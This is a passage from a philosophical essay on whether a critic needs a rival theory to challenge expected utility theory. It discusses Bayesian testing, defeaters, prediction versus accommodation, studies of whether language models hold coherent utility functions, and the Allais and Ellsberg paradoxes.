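Suppose we are 80% confident in a theory T, and T gives some evidence E a probability of only 0.05. Whether observing E should lower our confidence in T depends on how probable E is if T is false.

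| P(E given not-T) | P(T given E) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | about 0.95 |

In the top row, our new confidence in T is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10). In the middle row, E is equally probable whether or not T is true, so learning E changes nothing. In the bottom row, E supports T, because E is unlikely given T but even less likely given the alternatives. If all we know is that E had a probability of 0.05 given T, our new confidence in T could be anything from about 0.17 to 1.

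A critic without a rival theory can compare T only with not-T, which is not a theory and does not by itself assign a probability to the evidence E. P(E given not-T) is an average over all the alternatives to T, weighted by how probable each is if T is false. Some of those alternatives are theories that nobody has thought of. On this argument, the critic's evidence has no definite force until the critic specifies the alternatives.

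In *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) and earlier work, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that testing is contrastive. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. He argues that we should not test a hypothesis against its bare denial. When Arthur Eddington's expeditions measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, they tested general relativity against Newton's theory, which predicted about half as much bending. Nobody knew how much bending to expect if both theories were false.

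Sober also rejects the rule that we should give up a theory whenever something happens that the theory made very improbable. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, every possible sequence of heads and tails has a probability of less than one in a million million million million. The rule would therefore make us give up the belief that the coin was fair, however it landed.

The argument is sound, but it demands less of the critic than it may appear to. If T rules out E, then P(E given T) is zero and E refutes T, whatever the alternatives are. If T only makes E unlikely, the critic can lower our confidence in T without putting an exact number on P(E given not-T). In the example, any value above 0.05 is enough. A gambler who sees a die land on six ten times in a row can be fairly sure that this is more likely if something is wrong with the die or the person throwing it than if nothing is,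 even though she has only a vague idea of the alternatives and no theory of dice that she prefers.

Ngo's complaint about expected utility theory can take the same form. Let T be the claim that the theory describes capable agents well, and let E be its lack of striking predictive successes. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory that described them well would lack such successes 30% of the time, and one that did not would lack them 90% of the time. Then E lowers a confidence of 0.8 in T to about 0.57. Yudkowsky would say that 30% is much too low, because people had already credited shallower ideas with what his theory predicts. If he is right, the two percentages are close together and E hardly changes the confidence in T. He and Ngo could pursue this disagreement without either naming a rival to T.

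### Checking a model without a rival

Statisticians regularly find fault with models they cannot yet replace. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend the practice in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They recommend using a fitted model to simulate many data sets and comparing these with the real data. If the real data differ greatly from the simulations in some respect that matters, the model is wrong in that respect.

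Suppose our model is that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, and we observe fifty heads followed by fifty tails. The number of heads is exactly what we would expect. But simulating 100 tosses under the model typically produces about fifty separate runs of heads or tails, and the real data have two. We can tell that something is badly wrong with the model without knowing whether the coin has a strange mechanism inside it or someone sorted the results before showing them to us.

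A follower of Sober can reply that this particular sequence was no less probable, on the model, than any other sequence of 100 tosses. On this view, we find it damning because we counted runs, and presumably we counted them because we suspected that the tosses might not be independent, so we already had an alternative in mind. This seems right, but "the tosses depend on each other somehow" is too vague to be a theory of the coin, and nobody who demands a rival theory would accept it as one.

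The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a related solution. On her account, a claim passes a *severe test* if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced less agreement if the claim were false. This still requires us to say what to expect if the claim is false, so she recommends testing claims narrow enough to have definite denials. For example, Eddington could test whether starlight bends by more than Newton's theory predicts, since the denial is just that it bends by that amount or less. He did not have to survey every possible theory of gravity, but because the claim was so narrow, his test left much of general relativity untested.

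Expected utility theory is fairly easy to criticize without a rival theory, because its axioms can be tested separately. The claim that an agent's preferences satisfy the independence axiom has a definite denial. If an experimenter finds that they violate it, she has shown that the theory misdescribes the agent, and she doesn't have to say what would describe the agent correctly. She does need to specify in advance which outcomes count as the same, or a defender of the theory can redescribe them afterwards to make the preferences fit.

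### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

In the cases so far, the critic had some evidence that T makes improbable. Many objections include no such evidence. The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, or consideration that takes away one's justification for a belief. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the grounds for the belief support it. In Pollock's standard example, I believe an object is red because it looks red, and then learn that red lights are shining on it. Red objects also look red under red lights, so I have no reason to think this one is some other colour, but its looking red no longer gives me much reason to think it is red.

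An undercutting defeater can lower confidence a good deal. Suppose we were 50% confident in T until someone produced an argument for it. We judged that this argument was four times as likely to turn up if T was true as if it was false, so our confidence rose to 80%. If a critic then shows that the argument was just as likely to turn up either way, we should go back to 50%, even though the critic hasn't said what is true if T is false, or even suggested that T is false. Solum's reply to the slogan is that it does not take a theory to beat an argument.

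Ngo's objection to Yudkowsky was largely of this kind, and a rival account of AI would not have made it any stronger.

An undercutting defeater, however, doesn't affect other arguments for T, and Yudkowsky had others, such as the one from the Apollo programme. The defeater also needs support of its own. Merely remarking that the lights *might* be red isn't enough, because the same could be said of any object anyone has ever looked at. Critics of decision theories sometimes offer little more than a remark like this. "The theory may not apply here" becomes an objection when the critic adds a reason to think so, such as that a premise lacks evidence or that similar arguments have often gone wrong.

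### When nobody has found an alternative

A defender might treat the critics' lack of a rival as evidence for the theory. If clever people have looked hard for an alternative and failed, perhaps there isn't one. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger worked out when this reasoning is valid. One of their motivating cases was string theory, whose supporters point out that physicists have found no comparable way of unifying the forces of nature.

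They consider how many satisfactory alternatives to T exist, whether or not anyone has found them. An alternative is satisfactory if it meets the field's theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes predictions of its own. Their argument needs these assumptions:

- We are unsure how many alternatives exist.
- The more alternatives exist, the less likely T is to be empirically adequate, that is, to agree with the observations in its domain, including future ones.
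- The more alternatives exist, the less likely scientists are to find none. The harder the problem, the more likely they are to find none.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find any tells us nothing more about T.

It follows that the failure to find an alternative raises the probability of T. The theorem does not determine the size of the increase, which depends heavily on how likely a search would be to find alternatives if they existed. Suppose it is equally likely that there are no alternatives and that there are many, and that T has a probability of 0.8 if there are none and 0.2 if there are many, so 0.5 overall. If a thorough search would miss the many alternatives only 10% of the time, its failure raises the probability of T to about 0.75. If the problem is so hard that a search would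 miss them 95% of the time, the probability rises to only about 0.51.

Pointing out that a critic offers no rival does little to defend expected utility theory, because others have already proposed well-known rivals. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory is a rival account of how people choose. Lara Buchak has proposed a rival account of how they ought to choose, which lets agents give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory are alternatives to one another, so none of them is the only candidate.

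The application claim about advanced AI is a more promising case, because Ngo had no alternative to it. But one critic's lack of an alternative doesn't show that people had searched for one and failed. In 2021 few people had looked, there were no such systems to study, and the problem was hard, so even a failed search would have been weak evidence that no alternative existed.

The critics failed to find a compact theory of how capable AI will choose, but there may be no such theory. AI systems might choose in an untidy way that no short set of principles captures. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, whom Solum quotes, makes a similar point about economists who take physics as their model of a science. Biology is a great success, yet nobody expects to deduce the features of an organism in detail from a theory of evolution. If AI systems are like organisms in this respect, expected utility theory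 will be wrong about them even though every search for a rival theory will fail.

### Lowering confidence, ceasing to rely, adopting another theory

People who disagree about the slogan are often thinking of different responses to an objection. One can become less confident in a theory, stop relying on it, or adopt another. The slogan is trivially true of the last response, since nobody can adopt another theory without having one.

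An objection can lower our confidence in a decision theory even when there is no rival theory. It can undercut an argument for the theory, or it can present evidence that we have reason to think is more likely if the theory is false than if it is true. With a well-developed rival, we could often work out how much to lower our confidence, which is a good reason to want one.

We can stop relying on a theory without having another one, as long as there is something else we can do. *It takes a model to beat a model* (2020), a post on an economics blog, quotes the economist Jo Michell's parody of the slogan, in which a bridge engineer admits that his bridges keep falling down but says he will keep building them the same way until somebody suggests a better one. The engineer could stop building bridges. Stigler's 51% rule also overlooks the option of not acting. Suppose we gain 1 if we act on a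 forecast and it is right, and lose 10 if it is wrong. With a theory that is right 51% of the time, our expected gain is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10, or about −4.4 each time. If we lose nothing by doing nothing, we should do nothing, and we don't need another theory to work this out. Stigler's rule is sensible for someone who must bet one way or the other and loses the same amount whichever way she is wrong.

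Scalia's judge is in a harder position than the engineer because she can't decline to decide, but that doesn't mean she needs a theory. In *Does it really take a Theory to beat a Theory?*, the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet (2023) argues that American judges managed without one for generations. His example is *Wood v. United States*, a 1936 case about whether government employees could sit on juries in federal criminal trials. An earlier decision had excluded them, which by then disqualified a large part of Washington's population. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes considered English practice, precedent, the purpose of a jury and the burden on everyone else, and allowed them to serve. Tushnet considers this ordinary good lawyering, with no master principle behind it, and thinks such lawyering may serve people better than the best available theory would.

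Whether he is right about judges is an open question, and judging without a theory has dangers, such as letting people decide however they like. But these are reasons to compare the theory with what people would do without it, not to keep it by default. The same is true of Yudkowsky's reply that the modest critic will go on making forecasts, only with a worse theory. It is a good reply to someone who proposes to stop relying on expected utility theory, but a much weaker one to someone who only wants to be less sure of it.

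### When the theory is a norm

Almost all of the Bayesian argument concerned theories that make some observations more probable than others, which a norm for choice does not do. Suppose T is the claim that one *ought* to maximise expected utility, and we observe that most walkers leave their umbrellas at home when the calculation favours taking them. T assigns no probability to that observation. The outcomes of the walkers' choices do not test T either. A walker who takes her umbrella and meets no rain may still have chosen correctly, because she had to choose before she knew the weather.

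The Bayesian reason for demanding a rival does not apply when there is no observed outcome to serve as E, because there is then no P(E given not-T) to estimate. One could try to restore it by treating people's judgements as the evidence, so that E is the fact that thoughtful people find a certain recommendation absurd. We would then have to ask how often thoughtful people would find it absurd even if the norm were correct. That depends on how reliable their judgements are about cases of that kind, which we can study without proposing another norm.

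Some objections apply to norms just as they do to other claims. The norm that everyone ought always to maximise expected utility is false if there is a single case in which someone ought not to. A critic who offers such a case must convince us that it is a real counterexample, but she needs no general account of what people ought to do instead. Nor does she need one to undercut the arguments for the norm. If she shows that the usual defences of the independence axiom fail, for example, she weakens the argument for maximising expected utility.

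The practical version of the slogan is in one way stronger, because nobody can avoid choosing. Even leaving the umbrella at home is a choice. But people can choose without a general theory, as Hughes could, and a critic of the independence axiom may still refuse a gamble whose prizes are all worse than another gamble's. Tushnet doubts that normative theories compete in the way the slogan supposes. Outside comic novels about academics, he says, no one asks whether Robert Nozick's political philosophy "beats" Rawls's. He adds that a theory may fail to meet a minimum standard of plausibility before anyone compares it with another.

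Lakatos faced this problem because his falsificationism was a norm for scientists. In the 1970 essay he asks how one could falsify a norm, and answers that no disaster would disprove a theory of rationality and that we might not recognise the disaster anyway. He tested the simpler versions of falsificationism against celebrated episodes in the history of science, and rejected them because they implied that Galileo and Niels Bohr had been irrationally rash. He was more confident that Galileo and Bohr had reasoned well than he was in those versions. He then supplied a better rule, as his own principles required, but the cases of Galileo and Bohr would have been equally strong evidence against the simpler versions if he had offered no replacement.

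## Successful advance prediction as a test

An outsider who cannot follow a theorist's reasoning can still check whether the theorist's predictions come true, which is why Richard Ngo asked for some. But it isn't obvious why a successful prediction should count for more than a good fit with facts already known. The theory and the facts may be the same in both cases, with the only difference being which came first.

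### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* a fact if someone built the theory to fit it. Many people suspect that accommodating a fact supports a theory less than predicting it does. Suppose a scientist gathers some data, devises a theory that fits them, and then pretends to have predicted them. The survey *State of the field* quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner, who considered such a lie "akin to fabricating experimental results". The scientist would gain little by lying if prediction gave her theory no extra support.

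Early writers on the subject distinguished prediction from accommodation by time, so a theory predicted a fact if the theory came first. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, contrasts this with the approach of later philosophers such as John Worrall, who asked whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. On Worrall's approach, the long-known shift in Mercury's orbit can support general relativity, because the theory has no adjustable part that Einstein set to get the orbit right.

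A spring shows why it matters whether a measurement was used to build the theory. Suppose our theory is that a spring stretches by *k* centimetres for every kilogram we hang from it, but we don't know *k*. We hang one kilogram, the spring stretches by 3 centimetres, and we set *k* to 3. The theory now fits the measurement, but it would have fitted any other measurement equally well, so the fit is no evidence that stretch is proportional to weight. If we then hang two kilograms and the spring stretches by 6 centimetres, as the theory predicts, the theory has passed a test it could have failed.

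In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) trace the danger of accommodation to overfitting, or fitting a theory so closely to the data that it captures random variation as well as the pattern. Suppose a seedling is 1.0, 2.2 and 2.8 centimetres tall after one, two and three weeks. A parabola passes through all three points, while the best straight line misses each by 0.1 or 0.2 centimetres. But the parabola implies the seedling will shrink back to 1.0 centimetre by week six, whereas the line implies it will reach 5.6. Someone who had to predict the later heights would soon discover the parabola's error.

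Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. A theorist who counts complexity against a curve may safely use all the data at once. The main reply to people who demand advance predictions is therefore that timing matters only as a sign of how flexible a theory is and which facts its author used to adjust it. If we can see these directly, we learn nothing more from the theory's date. An early date can also mislead us, since someone who makes a thousand predictions and advertises the one that came true has shown very little.

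The reply is right, but it helps Yudkowsky only with people who can inspect his theory. For everyone else, the date is useful because it is evidence of what they can't see.

### What expected utility theory rules out

Expected utility theory can be tested by its predictions only if it makes some. Suppose Ann orders tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she orders tea again and pours it on the floor. If an outcome may be the complete history of what she does, we can again assign a utility of 1 to the history that happened and 0 to every other, so that Ann maximised expected utility on all three days.

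The same method works for almost any sequence of choices. If Ann did not know what the café would have in stock, we can give a utility of 1 to every history in which she follows her actual rule for responding to what she finds. We could even more easily give all outcomes the same utility, so that nothing she does could be a mistake. In Worrall's terms, we have used every fact about Ann to build her utility function, and we still can't use it to predict what she will order on Thursday.

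The recipe works only if outcomes include the choices themselves. It fails, for example, if we require Ann's utility to depend only on how much money she has and to increase with it. She then violates the theory if she knowingly pays £3 for something she could have bought for £2. So a prediction needs some restriction on what the agent values, and the representation theorems don't supply one.

The restriction can be quite weak. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, accepted or declined contracts for work that they might fail to complete. The researchers assumed only that utility *u* increases with profit. Suppose a model has wealth *w*, success would add *g*, failure would cost *l*, and the model thinks that it would succeed with probability *p*. It should accept if

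*p* × *u*(*w* + *g*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *l*) > *u*(*w*),

which is the same as

*p* > [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *l*)] / [*u*(*w* + *g*) − *u*(*w* − *l*)].

We don't know the right-hand side, but for given *w*, *g* and *l* it is a single number. A model therefore violates the restricted theory, whatever its utility function, if it accepts such a contract when it puts its chances at 40% but declines an identical one when it puts them at 60%. The researchers also worked out the utility function that each model approximately followed. All of these functions increased with profit, though the models were less averse to risk when they were losing money, much as prospect theory describes people.

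### A shopper who fails the test

Economists test a restricted theory of this kind on people's purchases. Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee, and would always like more of each.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Packets of tea bought | Packets of coffee bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 | 4 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 | 2 |

She spends £10 each week. In week 1, the basket she later bought in week 2 would have cost 4 × £1 + 2 × £2 = £8. She could have bought it and spent the remaining £2 on more tea, so she must prefer her week 1 basket. But in week 2, the week 1 basket would have cost 2 × £2 + 4 × £1 = £8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer her week 2 basket. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

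A defender can say that her tastes changed between the weeks, or that she likes a drink more when it is expensive. Either may be true, but a defender who says so abandons the restriction and should then say what to expect in week 3.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Paul Samuelson introduced this kind of test in 1938 and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains of purchases in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite set of purchases that passes a version of the longer test fits some well-behaved utility function. The test does not involve risk, so a shopper who passes it may still handle probabilities in a way that violates expected utility theory.

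### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth's prediction, from the comments on the 2021 transcript, is restricted to what a bacterium does at a given time. A bacterium needs resources such as energy, amino acids and membrane materials. It can often turn one resource, A, into another, B, and also turn B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings sometimes contain too much A and sometimes too much B. Doing both at once would usually waste energy. Wentworth predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to every resource such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products.

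To see how this prediction could fail, let *v* be the value of a resource, and suppose turning A into B uses up a unit of energy, E, while turning B into A yields none. If the cell runs the first reaction, then *v*(A) + *v*(E) ≤ *v*(B). If it also runs the second, then *v*(B) ≤ *v*(A). Together these imply *v*(E) ≤ 0. So the prediction is false if a cell runs both reactions at once while energy has positive value to it. More generally, positive values of the right kind exist if and only if no combination of the active reactions uses up resources and gives nothing in return.

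This prediction concerns utility but not expected utility. Wentworth only sketched a prediction for expected utility, using resources that an organism stores, such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might later face, with the same weights for every resource.

Wentworth expected some exceptions. Cells sometimes use energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a signal, and his simple model leaves out the value of doing so. If the prediction failed, he said, we would probably have discovered that the organism was doing something useful that nobody had understood. Adam Shimi, another commenter, objected that this sounded as if the theory would survive even if its prediction was false, and asked which parts of the theory could prove it wrong. Wentworth answered that his fallback was also a prediction.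 If biologists investigated an anomaly and found nothing new, he said, that would be strong evidence against expected utility theory. Shimi thought this was a great way to put it.

I think Shimi gave in a little too quickly. A biologist who finds nothing new can always look for longer, and can easily think of some benefit a wasteful reaction might have. The fallback is convincing only if we can test the proposed benefit separately, for example by removing the benefit and checking whether the cell stops wasting energy.

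In 2002 the biologists Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson calculated how fast the bacterium *E. coli* could grow on glycerol if it used its resources as well as possible. In such a calculation, a resource's value is the extra growth that one more unit would allow, and the best plan never runs a reaction that loses value. The bacteria grew more slowly than this at first, but after about 700 generations on glycerol they had evolved to grow at roughly the calculated rate. So the prediction looks good for bacteria that have adapted to their food and doubtful for those that have not, though slow-growing cells might also have been using their resources for something other than growth.

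Wentworth said he had seen no empirical results on his prediction, so by Worrall's standard this older experiment can still test it. But Ibarra and his colleagues based their assumption that bacteria maximise growth on the idea that evolution favours growth, not on expected utility theory, so Yudkowsky's complaint that shallower ideas get the credit applies here too.

The fallback has had at least one success. When *E. coli* has plenty of sugar and oxygen, it excretes acetate from which it could have extracted more energy. Markus Basan and colleagues explained this apparent waste in 2015. Burning sugar more thoroughly takes more protein per unit of energy, and a fast-growing cell has little protein to spare. Other cases are less clear. In 1995 James Russell and Gregory Cook described how some bacteria with plenty of sugar, but too little of another nutrient, burn off the surplus energy without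 growing. We could make the inequality above true by saying that energy is worth nothing to such a cell. But if we can set a value to zero whenever we see waste, the prediction rules out much less.

### Utility functions for language models

In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that highly trained AI would weight outcomes by their value and likelihood. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models choose as if they had utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, labelled A and B, and told them to reply with only the letter of the one they would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

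The researchers supposed that an outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) for a given model, and that its utility on any one occasion varies randomly around this average with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others, which guards against overfitting.

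A utility function predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, whereas tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

Cycles have nothing to do with probability, so the results on gambles matter more for expected utility theory in particular. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models grew, the utility fitted to a gamble came closer to the weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The same was true of uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was roughly the average over the possible candidates. When asked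 open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation, and they could have contradicted it, because the fitted utility is allowed to depend only on the outcome described, not on the occasion. But a shallower explanation also predicts much of this. Language models learn from human writing which outcomes people consider good, and larger models learn it better. A system that merely reproduced people's usual ranking would also produce few preference cycles.

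The fit also depends partly on how one treats answers that change with the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as its way of expressing indifference and count it as an even split. They have independent evidence for this interpretation. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the utility functions predict other answers better in many models.

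Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined one of the more alarming results from Mazeika and colleagues, who had inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons. They scored the answers differently from Mazeika and colleagues, so this is not an exact replication. Valuing all lives equally is also coherent. But the two formats suggest different utility functions, and someone who wants to predict what GPT-4o will do needs to know which to use.

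### Later tests of coherence

Other studies have found similar effects of format and setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the deployment context. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that when models estimate a user's preferences in dollars, their average answers to different kinds of question don't fit any one stable utility function of a simple, money-based form.

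In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated average returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to a different place on the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Buchanan and Foster treat the effect of position as a failure of rationality, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifference and average it out. The effect of the third investment does not bear on the independence axiom, which is about swapping prizes within a gamble, not adding options to a list.

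*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges Mazeika and colleagues more directly. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose the answers came from a single utility function plus random noise of the same kind for every item. Then if *x* usually beats *y* and *y* usually beats *z*, *x* should beat *z* at least as often as *x* beats *y* and at least as often as *y* beats *z*. The models violated this condition far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed.

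That isn't quite enough to refute Mazeika and colleagues, who let the noise differ between outcomes. If *x* is the best on average but highly variable, while *y* and *z* are steady, *y* may beat *z* nearly every time although *x* beats *z* less often. But unequal noise cannot explain a cycle in which *x* usually beats *y*, *y* usually beats *z* and *z* usually beats *x*, because on their formula the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose who should die in a car accident, it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

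They propose that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. This account often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. If they are right, many of these models resemble the coalitions in Ngo's later work more than a single maximiser. However, DeepSeek-R1 also seemed to have about four rankings of half-lives, which could differ only on a matter of fact.

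The most important question for Yudkowsky's prediction is whether more capable models are more coherent, and the evidence conflicts. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform, and found that preferences became both stronger and more coherent with capability. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests coherence on 100 "ladders" of statements that vary by degrees. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning made more difference than size. Both studies may be right, since size within one family of models is only one source of capability and the tests measure different things. But the prediction that coherence rises with capability has not yet succeeded on every measure.

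### From preferences to behaviour

The pessimistic forecasts about AI depend on AI systems acting to bring about what they prefer, not just giving consistent answers to questions about kayaks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

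| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference to how well the models worked, although other changes to the instructions did. An expected utility maximiser that prefers to avoid effort should work harder for a prize it values more, but only if it believes that the prize is real and that its effort will affect who wins. Perhaps the models doubted this. They worked less well for harmful outcomes, which suggests that they did not simply ignore what was at stake, though training to avoid harm could produce that effect without any calculation. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama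 and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

So the application claim has some support as an account of how language models answer questions, but much less as an account of what drives their other behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not to show that it has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to measure welfare. The systems in Yudkowsky's forecast would also be far more capable than most models in these experiments, so a reliable trend would be better evidence about them than any single model's score.

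None of this bears on whether an agent *ought* to maximise expected utility. GPT-4o's apparent willingness to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life would be no more reasonable if its choices fitted a utility function perfectly. Someone who accepts the norm can still say that GPT-OSS chose irrationally among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

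## Reflecting on the axioms after breaking them

If people's actual choices cannot refute a norm for choice, it is unclear what could. Leonard Savage, whose axioms extended expected utility theory to cases without given probabilities, proposed testing a norm by reflection. Someone who has tentatively accepted a norm should look for cases where it seems to recommend the wrong choice, and think each of them over. She can keep the norm if she decides that her first reaction was a mistake. But if she still wants to choose against it after thorough deliberation, she must abandon or modify it, because "that kind of discrepancy seems intolerable in a normative theory".

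A critic can use this test without a rival account, because she needs only a case and careful people willing to say what they think of it. Savage himself became one of those people in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais gave him a questionnaire at a conference in Paris.

### The Allais paradox

Allais asked people to make two choices. In the first, option A is $1 million for certain, while B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and D a 10% chance of $5 million. We can set out all four options as bets on the same three events:

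| | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Most of the people Allais asked chose A and D. To see why no expected utility maximiser can do this, let *u* be her utility function, with amounts in millions of dollars. If she prefers A to B, then

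*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1),

which contradicts the second line. The proof assumes nothing about *u*, so it makes no difference how cautious she is or how little she cares about a fifth million. A cautious person may choose A, but then she must also choose C.

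The table shows that she has broken the independence axiom, which Savage adapted as his "sure-thing principle". The axiom implies that a prize two options share should not affect the choice between them. A and B give the same prize as each other in the last column, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

Still, it is easy to sympathise with someone who chooses A and D. Choosing B means giving up a certain million and perhaps going home with nothing. Someone choosing between C and D will probably go home with nothing anyway, so one more percentage point of risk hardly seems to matter.

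### Savage's revision and Allais's reply

Savage chose A and D like everyone else. He later set out the options in columns, saw the conflict with his own principle and switched from D to C. The principle required only that he change one of his choices, so he could have kept D and given up A instead. But when he considered the first two columns alone, he found that he still preferred the million to the gamble. In his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, he wrote that in changing his mind he had "corrected an error".

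Allais thought that Savage had looked at the example from the standpoint of expected utility theory. As Guala (1999) recounts in *Economics and the Laboratory*, Allais complained that Savage presented the counterexample without mentioning the general theory behind it, so it naturally looked like a mistake. This is a fair complaint about the columns, which encourage us to compare the options one event at a time, as the sure-thing principle recommends, whereas we have to read along the row to notice that A is certain.

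Allais also denied that rationality requires independence. He defined a rational person as one who pursues ends that don't contradict each other and uses means suited to them. He added that she should respect *stochastic dominance*, which means never choosing a gamble if another gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing A and D violates none of these conditions.

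Savage and Allais could therefore apply the same test to the same choices and reach opposite verdicts, though neither was obviously careless. Savage had found a reason to change his choice, and Allais had found a reason to keep it, so a fair test would have to show both reasons to the person taking it.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg at first agreed with Savage. In 1954 he wrote that even people who did not follow the independence axiom would probably admit, on reflection, that they should. By 1961 he had found a case that changed his mind.

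An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win a prize if the next ball drawn is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win it if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference implies P(red) > P(black). The second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red), so no probabilities fit both preferences.

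In each pair, people choose the bet whose chances they know. They avoid what Ellsberg called *ambiguity*, which is having to rely on scanty or conflicting information about the chances. Their preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because within each pair a yellow ball gives the same result for both bets.

Ellsberg tried such examples on colleagues at faculty seminars and at RAND, and asked those who broke the axioms to think again. Some changed their choices, but others wished to keep theirs, including several who had felt committed to the axioms and were dismayed to find themselves breaking them. Ellsberg counted Savage among these deliberate violators. The historian of economics Carlo Zappia found nothing in Savage's publications or private papers to suggest that he ever disputed this (*Rationality under uncertainty*, 2018).

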